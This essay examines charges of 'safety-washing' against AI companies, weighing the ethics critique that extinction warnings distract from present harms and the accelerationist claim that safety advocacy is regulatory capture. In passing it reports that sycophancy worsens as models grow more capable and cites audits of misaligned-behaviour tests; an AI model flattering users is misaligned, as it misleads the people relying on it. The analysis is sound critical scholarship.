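# Accusations of safety-washing in AI and the costs of reflexive cynicism

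## What a charge of safety-washing claims

In October 2025 David Sacks, the White House's lead adviser on AI, wrote that the AI company Anthropic was "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering" (Pietsch, 2025, *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering*). Regulatory capture occurs when an industry, or some firms in it, bend regulation away from the public interest and towards their own. Sacks was accusing Anthropic of frightening people about AI to get laws that suit it.

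A charge of safety-washing claims that someone presents work, products or warnings as serving AI safety when they do little for it, in order to gain reputation, money or influence. The word is modelled on "greenwashing", which goes back to a 1986 essay by the American environmentalist Jay Westerveld. *A comprehensive guide to greenwashing phenomena, contexts, and trends* (Gatti, Conti and Seele, 2025) reports that Westerveld had found a card in a hotel room in Fiji asking guests to save the planet by reusing their towels.

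Writers on AI safety forums have used the word "safetywashing" since July 2022, when Adam Scholl proposed it in a post of that name. A commenter replied that people in AI ethics were already using it in 2018. Scholl's main example was a two-acre butterfly preserve in California owned by the oil company Chevron, which spends little on the butterflies and many millions on television advertisements about them. Scholl took this account from a book unfriendly to Chevron and admitted that it might be misleading.

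Ethics-washing is a related term in AI ethics. *Competing Visions of Ethical AI* (2026), a case study of OpenAI, uses it for cases where ethics becomes "a reputational asset rather than a binding constraint". All these kinds of washing depend on outsiders being unable to check a company's claims. *AI Washing and the Erosion of Digital Legitimacy* (2026) treats this as the main parallel between greenwashing and exaggerated claims about AI, because in both cases the company knows what it does and its customers and investors mostly cannot find out. One of the paper's examples is a company that publishes an AI ethics pledge with no policy, board or audits behind it.

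The analogy with greenwashing is weaker here because researchers do not agree on what makes AI safe. An inspector can measure a factory's emissions, and most people agree that lower emissions are better. In AI, some researchers think that training a chatbot not to insult people is a step towards controlling more powerful systems, and others think it has almost nothing to do with that. An accuser can therefore mistake a disagreement about method for fraud.

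Safety-washing also has a narrower, statistical sense, in which developers present a benchmark (a standard test for AI models) as a measure of safety when it tracks general capability. In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) looked for such benchmarks. They took the results of 26 chat models on twelve tests of knowledge and reasoning, found the single dimension along which the models differed most, and used each model's position on it as a capability score. Then they checked how closely the ranking by capability matched the ranking on each safety benchmark. The correlation was 82.2% for ETHICS, a test of everyday moral judgement, and 81.2% for TruthfulQA, a test of whether models repeat common misconceptions. For comparison, the mathematics sections of the SAT and the ACT, two American college-entrance exams, correlate at 81.5%. A developer can raise scores like these just by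 training a bigger model, and then advertise the rise as progress on safety.

Many benchmarks did not have this problem. Three tests of bias correlated only weakly with capability, and sycophancy, the habit of telling users what they want to hear, got worse as models became more capable. The correlation may also depend on which models are sampled. *Safety, or Just Capability?* (2026), an audit of safety tests for AI agents, found a correlation for misaligned behaviour of −0.44 in the original set of models and +0.07 among the 2026 models alone, though the uncertainty was wide enough that the change may not be real. Even a high correlation does not show whether anyone meant to mislead.

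### Four claims in one accusation

Most of the confusion about safety-washing starts with whether the charge implies intent. The word has two recognisable meanings in forum arguments. Some people hear an attack on a researcher's honesty, while others mean only that a company's incentives have distorted the research, perhaps without the researcher noticing.

An accusation of safety-washing can involve four distinct claims: that the speaker does not believe the warning (motive), that the work does not reduce risk (substance), that the speaker profits from the work or the warning (interest), and that the talk does harm, whatever the motive (effect).

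Suppose an AI company warns that its next model could help an amateur make a biological weapon. It ships the model with a filter that supposedly blocks such help, and lobbies for a law that would force every developer to build one. To show bad motive, an accuser would need something like internal messages in which executives laugh at the risk. To test substance, the accuser would hire experts to try to get past the filter. To show interest, the accuser would work out which companies can afford to comply with the law and which would gain customers from those that can't. To show effect, the accuser would have to trace what happened after the warning, for instance whether small developers closed or legislators dropped a more useful bill.

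None of these findings would prove the others. The executives might think the risk is nonsense and still have paid for a filter that works. The filter might fail because sincere engineers made a mistake. The company might profit from a real danger, as makers of smoke alarms do. The law might wreck small firms even if everybody who lobbied for it was honest. One finding can still make another more likely. Somebody with a lot of money at stake has a motive to exaggerate, which is a good reason to check the filter but doesn't show whether it works.

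Actual accusations tend to conflate claims about motive with claims about substance. In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on the industry to slow the pace of AI development. The journalist Judd Legum responded with *Is AI safety a smokescreen?* (2026), a title about motive. In the piece, he called Amodei's proposals "relatively toothless" and saw no substantive sign that Anthropic was reining in its own models. These criticisms are about substance and may well be right, but they don't establish motive. An executive might keep building because he didn't believe the warning, or because he believed it but expected rivals to continue regardless.

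The discussion can also shift the other way, from substance to motive. When Anthropic asked for rules on how the US Department of Defense would use its models, critics brought up the company's past inconsistencies. Takshashila's *Why Imperfect Actors Still Move Technology Forward* (2026), a commentary from an Indian policy institute, objects that this moved the discussion from whether the safeguards were worth having to whether anyone should trust Anthropic. The objection is mostly fair, though a company's record does matter if the safeguards rest on its word alone. It matters much less if someone else can enforce them.

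Research on greenwashing has had the same trouble for longer. Koch and Denner (2025), in *What is greenwashing*, collected 646 definitions from 332 journal articles and counted what each one included. Their categories line up roughly with the four claims:

| Claim | Nearest element in definitions of greenwashing | Share of definitions |
|---|---|---|
| Motive | Intent to mislead | 11.1% |
| Substance | A gap between what the organisation says and does | 38.9% |
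| Interest | A purpose, such as a better image or more sales | 38.4% |
| Effect | Hidden harm to the environment, consumers or society | 9.8% |

The match is loose, since wanting a better image is not the same as getting rich. Still, only about one in nine definitions of "greenwashing" explicitly mentions deliberate intent, while in everyday speech the word sounds like an accusation of lying. "Safety-washing" has inherited this ambiguity about intent.

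### Two ways to be wrong

A person deciding whether to make a charge of safety-washing can make two mistakes. A false accusation, or false positive, is a charge against work that is sincere and does what it claims. A missed case, or false negative, is real safety-washing that nobody calls out.

| | Somebody makes the charge | Nobody makes the charge |
|---|---|---|
| The work is safety-washing | Correct accusation | Missed case |
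| The work is sincere and does what it claims | False accusation | Correct silence |

Gatti and colleagues sort greenwashing in nearly the same way. Their example of a false accusation involves the fruit company Chiquita. Critics in Germany, Switzerland and Sweden dismissed the company's announcements about using less pesticide as empty rhetoric. Other scholars have answered that those critics expected the impossible, such as a huge grower giving up pesticides within weeks.

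They differ on the missed case, which they call only "potential" greenwashing. The idea comes from Seele and Gatti's *Greenwashing Revisited* (2017). Seele and Gatti thought that older definitions put too much weight on the intention to mislead and left no room for unjust allegations. They were right about unjust allegations, but their remedy was to make an accusation part of the definition, so that nothing counts as greenwashing until someone alleges it. This is an odd requirement, and Koch and Denner found it in only 1.7% of definitions. It would be a bad one for AI, because an ineffective safeguard is more dangerous when nobody has noticed that it is ineffective.

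Some cases fit no row of the table, because sincere work can be useless and cynical work can do some good. Scholl, for example, guessed that the hotel towel cards are mildly good for the environment and that some of the people who put them up really do care. An accuser who calls useless but honest work safety-washing is right that the work is useless but wrong about the motive. It makes more sense to check each claim in an accusation separately than to fit the whole accusation into a single category.

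Gatti and colleagues say that a false accusation damages a company's legitimacy as badly as a true one, because the public tends to side with the critics whether or not they are right. In their most dramatic example, activists posing as a spokesperson for Dow Chemical falsely announced on the BBC that the company would pay $12 billion over the Bhopal disaster, and Dow's shares fell 4.24% in 23 minutes. This is weak support for their claim, because investors may simply have been reacting to the expense of the payout. Whether false accusations or missed cases of safety-washing do more harm in AI depends on how common real safety-washing is and on what each mistake destroys.

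### Doubt, cynicism and the price of talk

Someone who doubts a company's safety promise may be sceptical or reflexively cynical. Scepticism means withholding belief until there is evidence, and changing one's mind when it arrives. Reflexive cynicism means treating every safety claim as self-interested before looking at the evidence. The two can sound alike until, say, an outside auditor publishes a favourable report on the company. The sceptic reads it and asks who paid for it and what the auditor was allowed to see, while the cynic assumes from the start that it is public relations.

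A sceptic may conclude, as a cynic would, that the company is lying, and the cynic may be right. *In Praise of Skepticism*, by the political scientist Pippa Norris, defines a sceptical judgement as a reasonably accurate forecast of what somebody will do, based on past performance and on the guardrails that deter dishonesty. By this definition, cynics underestimate performance and credulous people overestimate it. Norris, who draws on surveys from more than 100 societies, also thinks that people commonly underestimate the dangers of trusting too much, so the distinction is not a reason to be less vigilant.

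Most of what a company says about its own sincerity is what economists and political scientists call cheap talk, meaning statements that a speaker loses nothing by making, whether or not they are true. Sincere and insincere companies alike would write "Safety is our first priority", so the sentence may be true, but it does not help a sceptic tell which kind of company wrote it.

A costly signal is an act that shows sincerity because an insincere actor would lose too much by copying it. Political scientists use the idea to explain when one state can believe another's threats and promises. *Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms*, a paper on international relations, starts from the problem that nobody can credibly reveal their intentions if others know they have a reason to bluff. It describes two familiar solutions, "sinking costs", in which the sender gives up something at the start that it cannot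 recover, and "tying hands", in which the sender loses something only if it breaks the promise. CSET, a technology-policy centre at Georgetown University, has applied both to AI, and counts public commitments to test and evaluate AI models as a way of tying hands. These commitments work that way only if somebody will penalise the company for breaking them.

Expense alone does not make a signal credible. Chevron's advertisements cost many millions but gave very little evidence of how much Chevron cared for butterflies, because a company that did not care could buy the same airtime. A credible signal has to be harder for an insincere company to send than for a sincere one, and one can work out the difference case by case.

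### Who makes the charge

Four groups make most of the accusations, and they do not mean the same thing by them.

AI ethics researchers work mainly on harms that AI does now, such as bias, surveillance and labour exploitation. They direct the charge of safety-washing at work on existential risk, the risk that AI causes human extinction or a permanent loss of human control. *Competing Visions of Ethical AI* reviews a related complaint, that companies like to talk about "safety" and "trust" because talk of justice would be more disruptive.

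Accelerationists, who want AI built as fast as possible and oppose rules that slow it, accuse safety advocates of safety-washing. Nolan (2025) reported in *Reid Hoffman rallies behind Anthropic in clash with Trump administration* that Sriram Krishnan, a White House adviser, has spoken of an "AI safety industrial complex".

AI companies accuse each other of safety-washing. Uljan Sharka, who runs the European AI company Domyn, says OpenAI and Anthropic are lying about safety (VandeHei, 2026, *Europe's $2B AI upstart says OpenAI, Anthropic are lying about safety*).

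Safety advocates make this charge against companies that market themselves as safe. Scholl's original target was a start-up that planned to train AI to operate every software interface in the world and called this the "safest path to general intelligence". Scholl guessed that the project would do more harm than good, but added in a footnote that this judgement was based on the company's website, not on conversations with anyone who worked there.

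## AI ethics researchers who call extinction talk a distraction

Many AI ethics researchers believe that warnings about human extinction make it harder to protect people whom AI is hurting now. Alex Hanna, research director at the Distributed AI Research Institute (DAIR), and Emily Bender, a linguist at the University of Washington, make this argument in the Scientific American article *AI Causes Real Harm. Let’s Focus on That over the End-of-Humanity Hype*. The harms they list include wrongful arrests, deepfake pornography, wage theft by software that manages workers, and discrimination in housing, criminal justice and health care. In 2023 the Center for AI Safety, a research and advocacy group, published a statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war, and many AI executives signed it. Hanna and Bender call such warnings a "maneuver". They argue that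 company labs produce bad science about imaginary dangers, which draws regulators' attention away from existing harms.

Timnit Gebru, who founded DAIR, described the extinction story in June 2023 as a diversion by people who invest heavily in AI companies, according to *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues, 2025). She also questioned the credibility of anyone who had switched from praising AI to warning about it. That month Meredith Whittaker, president of the messaging service Signal, spoke of "a fantastical, adrenalizing ghost story" that hijacks attention from the problem regulation needs to solve.

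Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, a research centre that studies AI's effects on society, directs this charge at Anthropic. In remarks that the institute has republished, she says that Anthropic's safety policy has, from its first version, focused too much on future catastrophes and too little on what current AI can do, such as make ordinary chatbot errors. When Anthropic loosened the policy in February 2026, she said the company was dropping a "veneer of safety" to show that it was "open for business".

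The article that quotes Khlaaf adds that criminals have used Anthropic's model Claude in fraud schemes and in attempts to write malware, and that somebody recently used it to steal Mexican government data. These cases show that Claude does harm now, but not that Anthropic would have prevented them by worrying less about catastrophe. Breaking into a government's computers is also close to what people who plan for catastrophe worry about. Khlaaf treats both the policy and its weakening as marketing. That is consistent if the policy was always for show, but it is hard to see what Anthropic could have done with the policy that she would have counted in its favour.

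### The steps of the argument

Critics mostly make this case in interviews and opinion pieces, so Swoboda and colleagues rebuilt it as a formal argument with two premises. The first is that extinction talk increases hype and investment, lets executives dominate policy debates while they ask for self-regulation, lets companies turn the discussion towards future risks, and leads politicians to write laws about future systems. The second is that, if extinction talk has these effects, it distracts from the real harm AI does today.

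For each effect they asked whether it exists, whether extinction talk caused it, and whether it would reduce action on present harms. They concluded that the argument is "largely unsupported". One of the seven authors, Risto Uuk, works at the Future of Life Institute, which organised the 2023 open letter calling for a six-month pause in AI development. By their own logic, the critics should find that connection suspicious. It is at least a reason to check the paper's reasoning, parts of which are weaker than its conclusion suggests.

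### Whether fear sells AI

The hype charge is that warnings of extinction also serve as advertising. Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas (2024), in *Views on AI aren't binary — they're plural*, list ways this could benefit AI companies. A company whose product might end the world sounds technically impressive, and its jobs sound important. Investors may conclude that AI will be extremely powerful, and so may governments that don't want to lose a race. Bristow and colleagues add that well-meaning academics can promote corporate interests without intending to. This version of the charge concerns interests and effects, so it doesn't require bad faith.

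Critics found new examples in 2026. Quanta Magazine (2026) examined an alarming story about GPT-4 that OpenAI had published in the model's system card, a document describing a model's training and failures. OpenAI left out the human prompts and interventions, which made the model seem to have acted more independently than it had. Companies publish system cards voluntarily, though the cards look like compulsory safety labels, and Quanta Magazine suggests that a company might make its product sound scary because this is the best advertising there is. The omission is good evidence because anyone can check it against a fuller account of the test, but the advertising explanation is a guess about motive.

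The Montreal AI Ethics Institute made a similar complaint after April 2026, when Anthropic announced that it would not make its Claude Mythos Preview model generally available because the model's capabilities had grown so much. The institute compared such announcements to "FUD" (fear, uncertainty and doubt), a term that the former IBM engineer Gene Amdahl coined in the 1970s to denounce aggressive marketing. The comparison is imperfect, because Amdahl was complaining that IBM's salespeople frightened customers away from his company's machines, not from IBM's own. A company that frightens people about its own product takes a bigger risk, because they may ask for a ban.

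The effect is also hard to find in investment figures. Swoboda and colleagues report that investment in generative AI grew nearly eightfold in a year, to $25.2 billion in 2023, but they point out that the recent release of ChatGPT is a simpler explanation. They add that there is no evidence that extinction talk caused any of the growth. This is a little too confident, since they cite no study of what moved investors, and a modest effect could easily go unnoticed in a boom that size.

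The theory that extinction warnings are advertising is weakest when applied to people who gave up their jobs. Philip Ball, in *We're all going to die, but not from AI*, calls extinction by AI a story that the industry has imposed. But Fortune (2026) reports that Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate, left Google in 2023 so that he could speak freely about the risk, and that Jan Leike left OpenAI in 2024 with a public complaint that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". They may be wrong about the danger, but a company would not choose to advertise itself with a complaint like Leike's.

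Some industry executives also make the distraction argument. Nick Clegg, then president of global affairs at Meta, warned in 2023 that speculative predictions might crowd out nearer challenges. Aidan Gomez, who runs the AI company Cohere, called debating extinction an absurd use of the public's time. Dismissing extinction warnings because they come from people with a financial interest would mean dismissing these rebuttals too.

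### Executives and their version of safety

Executives are prominent in AI policy. Swoboda and colleagues reply that academics, politicians and philanthropists also signed the extinction statement, and that tobacco and energy executives dominated policy in their fields while playing down risks. So executives can take part in policymaking without talking about extinction, but this doesn't settle whether such talk gives them more influence.

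The best evidence that extinction talk might be a distraction comes from the companies' own documents. De, Lima and Zou (2026), in *What is Safety?*, searched the websites of OpenAI, Google and Anthropic for seven words, including "safety", "harm" and "accountability", took 25 documents from each company, and coded their content and language. The companies wrote readily about responsibility, which they divided among themselves, their users, governments and civil society, but were vague about accountability, meaning who has to answer for harm after it happens. Anthropic wanted any regulation to be "as surgical as possible". Google advised governments to be cautious about changing liability law, and preferred self-regulation, or regulation shared with industry, "in the vast majority of instances".

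One OpenAI document argues that the company must stay at the cutting edge of AI to deal with the technology's effects on society, because "policy and safety advocacy alone would be insufficient". This argument depends on AI being dangerous, since a company that thought its product harmless could hardly tell a government that the people building it are best placed to protect everyone from it.

De and colleagues are careful about what public documents can establish. Three companies wrote these statements for outsiders, and another reader might interpret them differently. Anthropic's request for surgical rules, for instance, comes from a document that also urges governments to act promptly. De and colleagues interpret the request as a company limiting its overseers, but somebody who sincerely feared a catastrophe might ask for the same thing, believing that a narrow law is easier to pass and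 harder to discredit.

Their findings also count against the distraction argument's claim that companies steer the conversation towards the future. The documents cover bioweapons and deceptive AI, but also bias, toxic output, misinformation, and users who trust chatbots too much. Swoboda and colleagues had offered weaker evidence on this point, such as the Google chief executive's apology for biased and historically inaccurate pictures from the company's Gemini model. Both sources suggest that companies talk about whatever threatens their reputation at the time, including many present harms.

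Deepak P., a computer scientist at Queen's University Belfast, worries instead that AI systems can be called "safe" while causing hidden harm. In *AI Safety*, Deepak P. (2024) imagines a woman whose job application an AI rejects for reasons that correlate with her race or gender. The software has no bug and nobody has hacked it. If it gives no reasons, she cannot prove discrimination, and the developer can keep calling the system safe. This is a fair criticism of any definition of safety that covers only visible failures.

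Deepak P. also claims that enthusiasm for AI safety has already changed European law. In the 2021 draft of the EU's AI Act, "safety" mostly meant the safety of people. In December 2023, after AI safety had become fashionable, a European Parliament press release promised that "AI in Europe is safe". But comparing a draft law with a press release shows very little about whether the law changed.

### Whether attention is a fixed budget

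The second premise holds only if attention is scarce, so that more of it for extinction means less for everything else. *The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk*, by Richards, Agüera y Arcas and colleagues, gives the fullest account of how this would work (one of its writers is a vice president at Google). It argues that governments can pass only so many laws a year, academics can study only so many problems, and funders have to choose. People also take cues from each other about what matters, so their attention gathers on the same issues. In its view, making extinction a global priority would therefore take attention and resources away from work on labour, privacy, biased decisions and the misuse of AI by authoritarian governments.

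Their premises are true, but the conclusion doesn't quite follow. If a legislature spends a week on extinction, it might give up a debate about fisheries rather than one about AI's current harms. News about one danger of a technology can also make people curious about the others. *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor* (2022) argues that the two agendas overlap, because the social and political damage that AI does now could magnify existential risks.

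Richards and colleagues make a stronger case when they discuss particular rules. A limit on the open release of AI models makes sense to someone who fears an AI beyond human control, but it could undermine transparency and help a few companies keep a monopoly. Swoboda and colleagues concede something similar about research, since cleaning bias out of training data helps with present harms but may do nothing about extinction. These conflicts between specific proposals are real, but they don't show that every warning about extinction deprives someone else of a protection.

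Calling something a distraction also assumes that it deserves less attention than it gets. Richards and colleagues openly say they think extinction by a rogue AI is extremely unlikely, and they compare it to a large asteroid strike, on which society sensibly spends little. Anyone who puts the probability at one in ten will reject the comparison. Bristow and colleagues think that disagreement over how likely AI is to escape control underlies many of the two camps' disputes, including the one about resources.

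Critics have often defended the low estimate by pointing to what AI cannot do. In *Beyond the Hype*, a summary of their 2025 book *The AI Con*, Bender and Hanna say that the technology behind the current hype rests on "a parlor trick". Models have improved too much for this to be a good reason to dismiss the danger. But the present harms don't depend on that claim. A wrongful arrest harms the person arrested just as much whether or not a chatbot can reason.

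### What five headlines did to public concern

Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested the argument on the public. They ran three online experiments between February and June 2024 with 10,800 people, 1,500 of them in the UK and the rest in the US. One group read five headlines, with their opening text, about AI as an existential threat, a second read five about its immediate harms, and a third read five about its benefits. A control group read nothing. Hoes and Gilardi had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the New York Times so that the groups' reading would differ in subject but not in style.

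Participants then rated existential risks, immediate risks and benefits on up to three measures: how capable AI was of causing them, how likely they were within ten years, and how big their impact would be. The extinction headlines raised ratings of AI's capability to cause existential harm by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first study and 0.25 in the third. If the distraction argument were right about the public, they should also have lowered the ratings for immediate risks.

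| Rating of immediate harms | Study | Scale | Change after extinction headlines | Adjusted P |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause them | 1 | 1–5 | +0.18 | below 0.01 |
| AI's capability to cause them | 3 | 1–5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| AI's capability to cause them | 3 | 1–10 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| Likelihood | 2 | 1–10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| Likelihood | 3 | 1–10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |
| Impact | 2 | 1–10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
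| Impact | 3 | 1–10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

The P value is the probability of seeing a change at least this large if the headlines made no difference, and the adjustment accounts for the number of tests. By convention, researchers call a result statistically significant when P is below 0.05. Only one of the seven results meets that threshold, and it counts against the critics, because people in the first study who read about extinction thought AI more capable of causing immediate harm.

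One result, the largest number in the table, gives the critics some support. In the second study, the extinction headlines lowered the perceived impact of immediate harms by 0.42 points out of ten, narrowly missing the usual threshold for statistical significance. The third study did not reproduce this result, and it is the better guide because it had more people and asked each of them to rate every statement instead of one per category. Its unadjusted P values suggest that it could have missed a fall of about 0.2 points, but probably not a much bigger one.

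People also started out more worried about present harms. In every group of the third study, they rated AI as more capable of causing immediate harms than existential ones, and more likely to do so. They expected both kinds of harm to have about the same impact if they happened, which is a little odd because existential harm here means the end of humanity.

Other evidence also suggests that extinction talk is unlikely to distract the public, because it doesn't hold people's attention. In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), who want people to engage with AI policy, tested messages on 1,063 respondents. They found that concern rises when the message is about jobs, relationships or mental health, and they argue that campaigns built on extinction have not produced sustained mobilisation.

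These results do not directly test the critics' claim, because participants read five headlines once and answered straight away, whereas the critics are complaining about years of coverage. That coverage has also grown. Fortune reports that a warning about AI by Jacob Coxon passed 100 million views within days in September 2026, while Leike's similar post two years earlier had drawn 6.1 million. Hoes states the finding more carefully than the paper's title does, saying in the University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios* that discussion of long-term risks does not "automatically" come at the expense of alertness to present problems.

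Using ratings is also a problem because a survey respondent can give every danger ten out of ten, whereas a legislative committee has limited time and must choose which dangers to address. The experiments included a ranking task, which does force a choice, but Hoes and Gilardi's main test of the distraction hypothesis uses the ratings.

### Laws, searches and grants

Institutions do have to choose, so evidence about them bears more directly on the argument. In late 2023, someone working in AI governance looked for such evidence and published a review that Swoboda and colleagues rely on. The reviewer disclosed being closer to the existential-risk camp than to the ethics camp, and called each of the five strands of evidence weak on its own.

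President Biden's executive order on AI came a few months after the wave of extinction warnings and covered bias, fraud, privacy and job losses. Joy Buolamwini, who founded the Algorithmic Justice League to fight bias in AI, had complained that same month that talk of existential harm shifts resources and legislative attention, but she called the order "quite comprehensive". Members of Congress also introduced bills on deepfakes, privacy and workers' rights. The UK's AI Safety Summit fits the critics' account better. Three of its four roundtables on risk dealt with subjects related to existential risk, and its organisers said that existing national and international processes were the best place to deal with bias and misinformation.

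The reviewer then used Google searches to estimate how interest in other topics changes when interest in existential risk rises, allowing for interest in AI generally. A rise of one standard deviation, a measure of how much a series normally varies, went with a rise of 0.3 standard deviations in searches for the Algorithmic Justice League and a fall of 0.3 in searches for copyright. The reviewer mentioned copyright as a possible exception to the reassuring pattern. But the estimates also include a small fall of 0.1 for "AI ethics", with a margin of error that excludes zero. None of this is solid, because the reviewer admitted that the model leaves out other things that could drive searches.

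Prominent ethics advocates, including Whittaker and Bender, gained Twitter followers faster during the surge of extinction coverage, some of them in sudden jumps. Ford Foundation grants to two AI ethics groups also became larger per year. In August 2023 the foundation gave the Algorithmic Justice League $1.33 million over three years, or about $440,000 a year, up from about $115,000 a year under its 2021 grant. It gave DAIR, Gebru and Hanna's institute, $1.1 million over two years, after $1 million over three. Grants take months to arrange, however, so the foundation may have settled some of these before the warnings had any influence.

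The last point was a comparison with environmentalism, where worry about climate change might have distracted from air pollution. Over the past decade, exposure to outdoor air pollution has fallen in richer countries and stayed terrible in poorer ones. The reviewer rightly found it hard to draw a lesson from this, since pollution could have fallen in rich countries even if worry about climate change had been a distraction.

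These figures rule out a collapse in attention to present harms during 2023, but they are much weaker evidence about whether those harms kept their share of attention. If total interest in AI triples, a group working on bias can gain followers and grants while its share shrinks, and critics who talk about finite attention should expect that share to shrink. To check that, someone would have to add up the grants, hearings or column inches on each kind of risk and see how the proportions changed.

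Later evidence on lawmakers is mixed, though it leans against the critics. Swoboda and colleagues point to California in 2024, where Governor Gavin Newsom signed several bills on deepfakes and other fake content but vetoed one on catastrophic risk from the largest models. One of Newsom's reasons was that the bill overlooked the dangers of smaller, specialised models, which is close to what ethics researchers say. In Britain, according to *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition* (2024), the House of Lords called apocalyptic fears exaggerated and said they must not distract policymakers, so at least some legislators had heeded the critics' warning. In the critics' favour, *Big bang, low bar*, a reply to a Nature editorial that urged people to stop talking about AI doomsday, notes that existential risk had reached the White House, Downing Street and the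 President's lectern in the European Parliament.

Extinction does not seem to have displaced every other concern among specialists. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) asked 272 experts to pick the three areas of AI risk, out of 24, that most concerned them for 2025 to 2030. Random choices would have given each area 12.5%. Weapons and cyberattacks came first with 26.8%, followed by the centralisation of power with 23.5% and disinformation with 22.1%. The experts had to choose between risks rather than rate each one separately, and their choices were spread widely. A single survey can't show what they would have chosen if there had been no warnings about extinction.

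In September 2026, *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models*, a review of research on human-like AI, still described the question of whether extinction talk is a distraction as contested. It accepted that Hoes and Gilardi's results weigh against distraction in individuals, but left open the effect on institutional agendas, funding, expertise and regulators' attention.

### Power over the agenda

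Critics can accept nearly all of this, because their main complaint is about who decides what counts as a danger rather than about headlines. The public may worry about bias as much as ever while a handful of executives and their favourite researchers tell governments what to do about AI. Lennard (2026), in *Tech CEOs’ Doomsaying Is a Distraction from Real, Existing Harms of AI*, objects to framing AI as a choice between apocalypse and redemption, which leaves out data centres and military AI while executives get very rich. In an article on military AI that the AI Now Institute republished, Khlaaf has said that companies' presentation of themselves as fighting for civilisation is "simply a cover" for concentrating power and funding. She was discussing national security, but her complaint is similar. The paper on the UN's digital compact gives a version from the global South, quoting a charge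 that wealthy countries are "minimizing future suffering while remaining ignorant of actual suffering".

This is the critics' best reply, and the documents De and colleagues collected give it some support. Buolamwini's approval of the executive order is weak evidence against the reply, since it suggests that people outside the companies were getting some of what they wanted. Again, it is unclear whether extinction talk brought executives into AI policy, because executives of rich companies get meetings with ministers in every industry.

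Someone could test this with public records. Parliaments publish witness lists for their hearings, so a researcher could compare hearings on catastrophic risk with those on copyright, bias or employment, and count the witnesses from AI companies, academics they fund, and groups that represent people AI has harmed. If companies supply many more of the witnesses when the subject is catastrophe, the critics have a point that public surveys can't refute. The researcher could also trace which clauses of an AI law came from company submissions and which came from civil-society proposals. Newspaper archives would allow a similar count of who gets quoted.

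The crowding-out claim could also be tested against the surges in extinction warnings in the spring of 2023 and September 2026. If extinction talk crowds out other work, bills, grants and news stories about surveillance or wage theft should fall as a share of the total in the months after each surge and recover when it passes. Clegg's and Gomez's interventions suggest also comparing executives who warn of extinction with executives who dismiss it. If both get the same access to ministers, extinction talk is not the reason they get it, and critics who want other people in the room would do better to campaign over who is invited than over what is discussed.

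## Accelerationists who call safety advocacy regulatory capture

AI ethics researchers worry that extinction talk leaves people with too little protection from AI, while accelerationists worry that it will frighten governments into slowing AI down and shutting new companies out. In the accelerationists' account, a leading company warns that AI is dangerous, the government responds with safety rules, and the rules protect the company from competitors. This accusation is easier to check than the ethics researchers' charge that extinction talk is a distraction, because laws, lobbying reports and campaign donations are on the public record.

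### How a safety rule can protect a market leader

Suppose a law required every developer of advanced AI to spend $5 million a year on testers, lawyers and outside auditors. A company with revenue of $5 billion would spend 0.1% of it on compliance, while a start-up with revenue of $20 million would spend a quarter. The start-up might close or sell itself to the bigger company. Economists call the deliberate use of this effect "raising rivals' costs", after a 1983 paper by Steven Salop and David Scheffman. It can be profitable even when the bigger company's own costs rise.

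Privacy law offers some evidence that regulation can favour large companies. The EU began enforcing its General Data Protection Regulation in May 2018. Garrett Johnson, Scott Shriver and Samuel Goldberg tracked more than 27,000 websites and found that within a week the sites had cut their use of outside technology vendors by 15% for EU visitors. Sites dropped small vendors more readily than large ones, so the vendor market became 17% more concentrated, which mostly benefited Google and Facebook. Most of the change had faded by the end of the year, though it lasted among advertising vendors. Neither Google nor Facebook had campaigned for the law, so a rule can favour big companies even if none of them planned it.

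A law burdens a leading company even less if the company already does what the law requires. When Anthropic endorsed SB 53, a Californian bill on AI transparency, in September 2025, it said the bill would formalise practices that it and many other frontier companies (those building the most advanced models) already followed.

Some critics think safety advocacy is really aimed at open-source AI. Anyone can download an open model and run it, so its developer can't withdraw it or monitor its users. A law requiring developers to do either would in effect ban such models, which are a cheap alternative to what OpenAI and Anthropic sell. Andrew Ng, a co-founder of the research group Google Brain, said in October 2023 that some large companies would rather not compete with open source and were creating fear of human extinction. Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, accused the heads of OpenAI,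 Google DeepMind and Anthropic of attempting regulatory capture. He repeated the charge in November 2025, after Anthropic reported that hackers had used Claude in a largely automated espionage campaign. Meta had released many of its own models openly, so LeCun's employer also had a stake.

Fear of AI can win votes for regulating it. The Institute for Law & AI reports that Representative Lori Trahan, a Democrat, wrote that the announcement of Mythos's hacking abilities motivated her to support a federal AI safety bill. This fits the accelerationist account very well, since Anthropic had described its own product as dangerous and a legislator backed a law on products like it. But legislators ought to respond this way if the product really is dangerous.

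*Anthropic splashes out $40M in fight over AI regulations in Congress* (Earle, 2026) reports that by September 2026 some members of Congress were also making the accusation. James Andrew Lewis, a former US diplomat, told Earle, "You get a benefit from regulation because it hinders your competitors." Sam Altman, chief executive of Anthropic's competitor OpenAI, has accused Anthropic of "fear-based marketing".

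### Baptists and bootleggers

The usual name for this kind of alliance, "bootleggers and Baptists", comes from a 1983 article by the economist Bruce Yandle in the magazine *Regulation*. Many places in the American South banned Sunday alcohol sales. Baptists supported the bans on moral grounds, and bootleggers, who sold alcohol illegally, benefited because they had no legal competition that day. Politicians could please both groups while giving only the Baptists' reasons, and the two groups never had to meet.

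The idea is most useful for examining the details of a rule, because a bootlegger cares about details that a Baptist may overlook. After Congress amended the Clean Air Act in 1977, regulators required new coal-fired power stations to install "scrubbers", which remove sulphur from the smoke, even if they burned low-sulphur western coal. Bruce Ackerman and William Hassler, in *Clean Coal/Dirty Air* (1981), traced this requirement to an alliance between environmentalists and the producers of dirtier eastern coal. It was a needlessly expensive way to clean the air, but it kept the eastern producers from losing customers.

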